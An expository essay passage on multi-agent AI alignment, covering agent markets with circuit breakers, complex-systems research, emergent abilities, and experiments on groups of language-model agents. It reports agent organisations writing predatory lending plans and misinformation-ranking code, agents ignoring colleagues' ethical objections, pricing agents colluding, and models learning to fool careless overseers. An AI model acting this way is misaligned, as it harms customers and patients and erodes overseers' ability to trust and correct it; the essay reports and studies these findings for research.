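The circuit breakers would have several levels. The market might first raise charges for one group of agents or limit how many requests they can make, and pause all agents only in an emergency. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret so agents could not plan around them.

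Experience in stock markets supports this precaution. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Prices fell 7 per cent on two of the first four days, and regulators dropped the rule, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the market closed. In the 2010 crash, however, prices recovered just after the five-second pause, so the design of a circuit breaker seems to matter a lot.

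A deposit deters cheating only if it is large enough. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating, keeps the money even if it is caught, and has a one in ten chance of being caught. A $5,000 deposit makes the expected loss only $500, so cheating still pays. To deter it, the deposit must exceed

gain from cheating / probability of being caught

which is $10,000 here. This works for overcharging a customer. But no deposit would cover a catastrophe, and an agent that doesn't care about money has no reason to fear losing it.

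Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very powerful AI, because regulators can watch transactions but cannot easily read an AI's reasoning. The flash crash makes this less reassuring, since regulators took months to explain it even with detailed trading records. Records may also contain no sign of misconduct. Economists have found that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by responding to each other's prices, without exchanging messages.

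The market is not meant to replace ordinary alignment. Each agent would have to be aligned individually, resist attacks and accept being switched off before it could enter.

### What prices leave out

Even a market that works perfectly gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose an advertising firm bids $10,000 for a week of computing time to make its advertisements slightly more effective, while a patients' group that wants the same week to search for a treatment can afford only $500. The firm wins, although the patients may need the time far more. Hayek explained how prices direct tin to the buyers who will pay most for it, but willingness to pay is a poor measure of need when some buyers are much richer than others. Equal budgets would solve this inside the market, as long as they stayed equal.

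Prices also leave out harm to people who are not part of a trade. Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm, which Arthur Pigou proposed in the early twentieth century. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to a database that many agents share. An agent that fills the database with repetitive material makes other agents' searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a higher fee the more its entries resembled existing ones. If a redundant entry earns the agent 1 cent and costs the others 2 cents in total, a 2-cent fee removes the incentive to write it.

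But whoever sets the fee has to know that the harm is 2 cents. Hayek's objection to central planning applies here too, because the people who suffer a harm know most about it and no market factors their losses into the price. A program can estimate how repetitive a database entry is, but nobody has a comparable formula for the damage a million persuasive agents might do to an election.

A market for AI agents needs people outside it to decide how much each agent gets to spend, which harms to tax and what no one may sell. Those people would have great power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful humans, or the AI itself, might take control of the central registry and the overseers and use them for their own ends.

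Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, favour many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one, with individuals and communities choosing which aims their AI should support. This arrangement is closer to a society than to a market, and it would limit the damage if someone took control of one centre. However, it would also make rules that everyone needs to follow, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, harder to enforce.

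### Alignment problems at every boundary

Societies contain firms, parties and states as well as individuals, and these organisations often pursue aims that few of their members share. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022) sets out a research programme based on this observation. The group is at Charles University in Prague, and its core members were Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak. The announcement describes an alignment problem at every boundary between systems with different goals. Goals may differ between an AI and its developers, between the developers and their company, and between the company and its government.

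Researchers usually work on one boundary at a time, which is sensible if the problems hardly affect one another. Kulveit's group thinks there is a good chance that the problems interact strongly. For example, developers might build an extremely persuasive AI that does exactly what they want. That would solve the problem at their own boundary, but if a political party then used the AI to win votes, the problem between citizens and their government would get worse.

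The group wants a mathematical theory of such relationships. Game theory describes agents at the same level, such as two rival firms, but there is no equally good theory of how a firm relates to its employees or a movement to its followers. Theories of voting explain how members' preferences become a group's decision, but not how a group changes its members, as a cult does. One reader pointed out that economists who study organisations have long worked on these relationships. Their difficulty in finding simple answers may mean that the theory the group wants does not exist.

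Similar conflicts occur within a person. Someone may want both to quit smoking and to have a cigarette, and an assistant aligned with one wish will frustrate the other. The group fears that an AI might resolve such conflicts by pressing people to become more consistent, which would make them easier to serve but could change them in ways they would not have chosen.

Yudkowsky objected that the boundary between developers and a powerful AI is far harder and more lethal than all the others. In his view, politics and management have almost nothing in common with the technical problem of building an AI that does not kill everyone, and drawing them on the same diagram encourages people to work on the easier problems. The group replied that AI will probably improve gradually. Even the most powerful system would then be weaker than the rest of the world for some time, and people would need to manage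 a whole population of AI systems. Two other readers doubted that the disagreement was really about gradual progress.

Yudkowsky is right that if one system could soon overpower everyone, aligning that system would matter most. But even in his scenario, the boundaries are not independent, because competition between companies and between states affects how long developers spend on the technical problem before they release a system. This is a good reason to study the boundaries together, but it is weaker support for a single theory of all of them, because negotiating a treaty and training a neural network may still require quite different skills.

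### Learning from natural systems

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit said that AI alignment would be more likely to succeed with something like a physics of intelligent systems than with a collection of practical rules. The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) was based on the same idea. Its organisers hoped that people who study brains, evolution, economies or legal systems would notice things about AI that computer scientists had missed.

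The first fellowship, in the summer of 2022, paired 20 fellows with 14 experienced alignment researchers for twelve weeks. The organisers judged that six to ten fellows made interesting progress on promising research, in areas such as how brains shape their own rewards. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. The organisers admitted that the fellows had produced too little that others could read, and that ideas from other fields were hard to apply to current machine learning without more technical training.

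These results show that the programme attracted able people to the subject, but the organisers judged their own work and had no comparison group. Twenty computer scientists with the same money and mentors might have done better or worse.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was sceptical of the approach. In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a December 2023 dialogue with Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, he said that this kind of thinking was "usually a trap". He had spent a lot of time on work by complex-systems researchers, some of it from Santa Fe, and often concluded that they weren't really saying anything. He also thought that general ability matters more than expertise in a particular field, and said it was not that rare to win Nobel Prizes in two fields. It is actually extremely rare. Marie Curie won in physics and chemistry, and Linus Pauling's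 second prize was for peace.

Ammann agreed that people had done some bad or hollow work under the label and did not want to defend the field as such. Arguments about particular ideas are easier to settle. Negative selection, for instance, gave computer scientists a working algorithm that anyone could compare with a checksum. A LessWrong commenter suggested making such comparisons systematically, by trying several methods on one problem in the same simulated environment and deciding beforehand what would count as a better answer.

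### Complexity as a warning

Other researchers see complexity as a reason for caution. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that neural networks are complex adaptive systems because their many components interact and change together during training. He pointed out that attempts to control such systems often backfire. For example, a new road meant to relieve congestion can attract more drivers, and an interest rate cut meant to help the economy can encourage a bubble. Steinhardt thought the usual engineering approach to safety, which relies on reliable parts, separate modules and spares, would not be enough.

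He drew several lessons for AI developers:

- Use different models, so that they do not all fail in the same way and some can check others.
- Train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, in the hope that they will learn to have limited aims in general.
- Avoid runaway feedback, especially when a model's improvements help it to improve further.
- Start training with good human overseers. A model that starts with careless ones may learn to fool them and then improve its deception as the overseers get better.

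He also thought that developers should leave some systems unbuilt.

One reader found the argument circular: if people call a system complex partly because it is hard to understand, then complex systems will naturally be hard to control. Steinhardt's definition avoids this problem because it mentions only components that interact and adapt. But his examples are mostly cases where control failed, although his definition also covers systems with what Holland called lever points, such as traffic that one steadily driven car can smooth.

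The same reader complained that Steinhardt blamed all kinds of failures on "interactions and feedback loops". The complaint is fair, because a feedback loop can stabilize a system or drive it out of control, and a useful warning has to specify which. Steinhardt's examples also mostly describe a single attempt at control. A government that sees a policy fail can change it and try again, though this is less reassuring when the first failure could be a disaster.

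Diversity among AI models could help or harm. In Miller and Page's hive, diversity steadied the temperature but made the defence escalate. Different AI models should be less likely to share a blind spot, but if each becomes more aggressive when it sees others doing so, a diverse group may contain one that sets off the others. Steinhardt himself noted that AI systems with different goals might compete in ways that make the whole group behave worse.

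He also considered the objection that artificial neurons, unlike traders or cells, are not agents. He replied that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, and that a model in use belongs to a larger system that includes its users. There is little evidence for the first reply, but the second is clearly true. For example, when a developer blocks one way of misusing a chatbot, some users look for another, and the developer has to respond again.

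### Do language models have emergent abilities?

Steinhardt argued that neural networks behave like other complex systems, citing the new abilities that often appear when developers make them larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues had called an ability of a language model emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some tasks, including arithmetic, models of many sizes scored close to zero, while somewhat larger ones did much better. Nobody could have predicted this improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

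In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
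| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's skill with single digits improves steadily, but its score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic scores largely disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in the performance of image-recognition networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

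The jump still matters to anyone who needs the sum to be right, but someone tracking accuracy on single digits could have predicted it. In these cases, the jump was a surprise because people measured the wrong quantity. This does not explain every case, however. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's general accuracy at predicting text passed a threshold, even with scoring that gave partial credit.

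In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) question whether a jump in test scores is the right evidence of emergence. They argue that in complexity science, emergence means that a coarse-grained description of a system can replace a detailed description of its parts. To show that an ability is emergent in this sense, researchers would have to find a simpler organisation inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they associate with doing more with less. A model that learned a separate trick for each of a thousand tasks would have many abilities but little intelligence of this kind.

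By that standard, the jumps only weakly support Steinhardt's premise, but most of his lessons do not depend on them. Users would look for ways round a safeguard even if every ability improved smoothly, and a model could learn to fool careless overseers without any sudden change. Developers could test the lesson about overseers by training one copy of a small model with careless overseers who gradually improve and another with good overseers from the start, then counting how often each copy deceives people.

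## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in groups. A group may behave badly even if each of its members behaves well alone. Researchers can check for this by comparing a group of copies of a model with a single copy. They can rerun the group as often as they like and measure how one agent responds to almost any situation.

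### Settling on a letter

A group can have a preference that its members seem to lack. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if not. Agents remembered their last five rounds and did not know they belonged to a larger group. When the list had ten letters, groups of each of the four models tested settled on a single letter.

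Ashery and colleagues then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with empty memories picked them about equally often, but the groups favoured M:

| Model | Single agents that picked M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
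| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |

Every Llama 3 group settled on the letter that single agents had picked slightly less often. The result for Claude is weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

The bias came from how agents responded to earlier rounds. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched, and nearly always switched to their partner's letter after one mismatch. After two mismatches, they treated the letters differently. An agent that had played M and then Q, against partners who played Q and then M, picked M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third round, agents were picking M about 56 per cent of the time overall. M was then more likely to produce a match, so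 agents were more likely to keep it.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that the group's bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents, but that depends on what the researcher asks the agent to do. An agent with an empty memory gives no hint of the bias. For two of the models, however, Ashery and colleagues also measured what an agent does with every possible memory. Anyone could use those measurements to simulate the group and see which letter wins, so the bias is at most weakly emergent.

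The last two columns of the table come from groups that already agreed on one letter. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter and found how many it took to convert the group. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Among these AI agents it ranged from 67 per cent down to zero, the latter because Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. The choice of letter was harmless, but a small minority might be able to spread a bad norm in the same way.

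### Following the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions instead of letters. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics ranging from immigration to a preference for cats or dogs. They put agents in groups of 50, then repeatedly picked one at random, showed it which opinion every other agent supported, and asked it to choose between the two. The agent had no memory, even of its own previous choice.

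The group's opinion, m, is the number of agents that support A minus the number that support B, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when all support B, to 1, when all support A. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's own leaning towards A.

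Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, it chooses A only about 6 per cent of the time. A group that starts there will stay there for a very long time, with about 97 per cent supporting B, even though every member leans slightly towards A. A group can get stuck like this only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning is smaller than

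√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a β of 2, the limit is about 0.27, so a group whose members had a leaning of 0.3 would return to A.

For groups of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the outcome depended on the starting split for some pairs of positions but not for others. Groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved to the first. When 90 per cent of the agents started with the second, almost every group stayed with it. But groups of the same model always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. According to the formula, Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the pairs. The figure was about 60 per cent for a small Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

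De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion. Thirty-five of them converted 50 Gemma agents on the question of gender, and the group kept its new opinion after the 35 left. On energy, even 225 of these agents had only a temporary effect. For some pairs of opinions, a minority of less than 10 per cent was enough to convert the group.

They call a group misaligned if it ends up opposing the opinion it would have reached from an even split, so a group can be misaligned even on a trivial question, such as one about cats and dogs. The prompt gave agents nothing to base their opinions on except the other agents' opinions, which probably encouraged them to conform. An agent with a task to do and evidence to consider might follow the majority less.

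De Marzo and colleagues measured how one agent responds to majorities of different sizes, put the two resulting numbers into a formula, and predicted fairly accurately when whole groups would tip. These results suggest that group phenomena like these can be predicted from individual behaviour, although the researchers write that they "cannot be predicted from individual behavior alone". Knowing only what an agent chooses when alone would not have been enough for this prediction.

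### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had far more agents than any of these experiments. De Marzo and colleagues write that its agents formed structures and statistical patterns typical of human social networks. These patterns are weak evidence about what the agents were like, because in Music Lab, showing download counts was enough to make songs' success more unequal.

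It is also unclear how much of the activity was the agents' own. People set them up, wrote their instructions, and could tell them what to post. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. An agent left to itself checks Moltbook at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that someone is prompting it. Li traced six episodes that had attracted wide attention, including one in which agents seemed to found a religion. None began with an account that was clearly acting on its own, and three began with accounts that posted irregularly. Timing is indirect evidence, but it is a good reason not to treat these episodes as spontaneous.

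### Organisations that drop ethical concerns

Agents at work usually have different jobs and a common goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents on twelve tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, a consultancy of agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, a team of programming agents built software.

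In one consultancy task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent. It mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of minorities, who refinance their loans and pay late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and suggested fairer products instead. An organisation of agents proposed finding postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000, designing loans that customers would keep refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

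Other AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics, using criteria based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The single agent's proposal scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics, and the organisation's scored 5.5 and 2.5. Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from organisations also found the organisations' less ethical.

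The business scores are harder to interpret because the graders were told to mark down any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. An agent that refused a harmful request was therefore bound to score badly, so being more effective in the consultancy partly meant being more willing to do what the client asked. The software tasks avoid this problem because Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured the results.

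One of these programs had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. In one run, a single agent's program chose articles that attracted 2.7 million views, and 20 per cent of them were misinformation. An organisation's program chose articles that attracted 4.1 million views, but 88 per cent of them were misinformation. One agent in the organisation had promised in a written description to limit misinformation, while another had written code that ranked it first. The ranking may have been a mistake rather than a decision to mislead readers, because it would make sense to put articles with high misinformation scores first in a queue for checking.

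Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the agents' messages. Managers split the work into narrow tasks and left out the ethical limits, so an agent preparing financial projections did not consider who would be harmed. When an agent did object, others often ignored it and stopped emailing it. Reviewers were little help because they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

They then repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the difference between organisations and single agents on a scale from 0 to 1:

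| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

In the third task, programs decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and could save money by treating fewer. In this task and the consultancy task, switching to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethical gap between organisations and single agents, but it also removed nearly all of the organisations' business advantage. In the news recommendation task, the switch made both more careful by the same amount, so the gap remained.

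The gap was not universal even among older models. With GPT-4.1, single agents scored about as badly on ethics as organisations did. With GPT-5 mini, organisations often did worse at business because the agents could not format their emails correctly.

### Who speaks first

Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy and found that how the agents were connected made little difference. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, concluded nearly the opposite. They had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications in turn. All four were copies of one model, instructed to act as a risk manager, a data scientist, a regulator or a consumer advocate. Each saw the recommendations of those before it, and the last one decided.

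Changing only the order in which the agents spoke affected how many applicants got loans. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4 to 95.4 per cent across the 24 possible orders. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 71.5 to 93.2 per cent. Qwen 2.5 72B had a similar range over the eight orders tested. Approval rates tended to be lower when the risk manager spoke first.

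Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make such problems worse, but the range fell from 59 percentage points with the small Llama to 21.7 with the large one. Their better evidence is that agents based on the large models agreed with one another more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Later agents must sometimes have been following earlier ones, because the order would not have mattered if all copies of a model would have reached the same judgement alone.

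The effect of order disappeared when each agent assessed the application without seeing the others' recommendations and a fifth agent made the decision. With the small model, however, the deciding agent approved 98 per cent of applicants, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. With the large model, it approved 75 per cent of those with low scores and 90 per cent of those with high ones. Independent assessment is therefore a promising remedy if the deciding agent is capable enough. Bajaj and colleagues did not establish who should have received a loan, so their results show how consistent each arrangement was but not whether its decisions were right.

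### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In some markets, learning programs harm customers without misunderstanding their instructions. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates how much profit will eventually follow from each price it could set in each situation. The situation here is the set of prices that the firms charged last time. After each round, the program updates its estimate for the price it chose:

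new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much it values future profit. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than they would in a competitive market, although they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and then prices gradually rose again. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price, and one could earn $15 today by undercutting the other. If both then earn only $6 a day for four days, the shop that cut its price makes $39 over five days instead of $50. Nobody has to program the punishment, because each program tries price cuts and lowers its estimate of what a cut is worth when lower profits follow.

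Such collusion may not happen often in practice. *Artificial Collusion*, a later analysis of Q-learning, found that the programs learn to collude only over periods too long to matter to a firm. The simulations also assume that all the firms use the same algorithm and start at the same moment. In 2024, however, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached high prices, and that innocuous-looking changes to the agents' instructions could affect how high the prices were.

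*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extended the idea to financial markets. Its simulated traders have some information about an asset's value, but large orders move the price and reveal that information. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $10 is worth $12, each share they buy adds 1 cent to the price, and both pay the final price. If each buys 50 shares, the price reaches $11 and each makes $50. If one buys 75 shares while the other still buys 50, the first makes about $56. But if both compete in this way, each ends up buying about 67 shares and making only about $44.

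The learning traders kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement. Fair Observer describes two ways this happened. In the first, the traders punished aggressive trading by responding to price movements, so they did not need to know who had placed a large order. In the second, the programs shared a learning bias. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck may stop placing large orders, and so never learn that they are usually profitable. Either way, the price stays further from the asset's value, which makes it less informative for everyone else.

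Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without agreement or intent. This matters in deciding whether anyone broke the law, but customers pay the same high price either way. The programs were also aligned only with their owners, who wanted profit.

### Does alignment carry over from parts to whole?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the experiments on opinions, organisations and loan decisions to argue that "alignment does not compose". If testing individual models is supposed to make them safe to release, they must still behave well when they interact with other models. If the group needs a separate test, the guarantee from the individual tests does not extend to the group. A group that passes will then deal with people, companies and governments that react to it, so the same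 problem arises for that larger system.

One of Großmann's examples is software that predicts crime. If it sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, and the software uses those records to send still more police. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

Großmann grants that the experiments define alignment in different ways and that none shows that its individual agents were perfectly aligned. This weakens the argument considerably, because individual agents were at fault for much of what went wrong in the groups. An agent that stops emailing a colleague who raises an ethical objection is itself behaving badly, and so is a reviewer that approves work without checking it properly. Tests on single agents missed these faults because an agent tested alone has no colleagues. The experiments are therefore good evidence that developers should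 test agents in groups, but they do not show that a group of perfectly aligned agents would behave badly.

Großmann's conclusion is still right, because even a perfectly aligned agent can act only on what it knows. Suppose a hundred hospitals each have an agent that orders an extra week's supply of a drug when stocks run low. Each order is sensible, but together they may empty the warehouse and leave some patients without treatment. One such case is enough to show that good agents do not guarantee a good group. It doesn't show how often groups fail, and the results with Opus 4.5 suggest that the difference between a group and its members can be very small.

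In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave groups of five language-model agents a shared resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models took too much, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Telling agents about the combined effect of their actions can help them preserve it.

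The agents did significantly better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Being able to talk to one another also helped. But the prompt included the safe amount, so the agents had less to calculate. The hospitals' agents would need a similar figure, and calculating it would require knowing how much of the drug was left and how many hospitals were about to order it.
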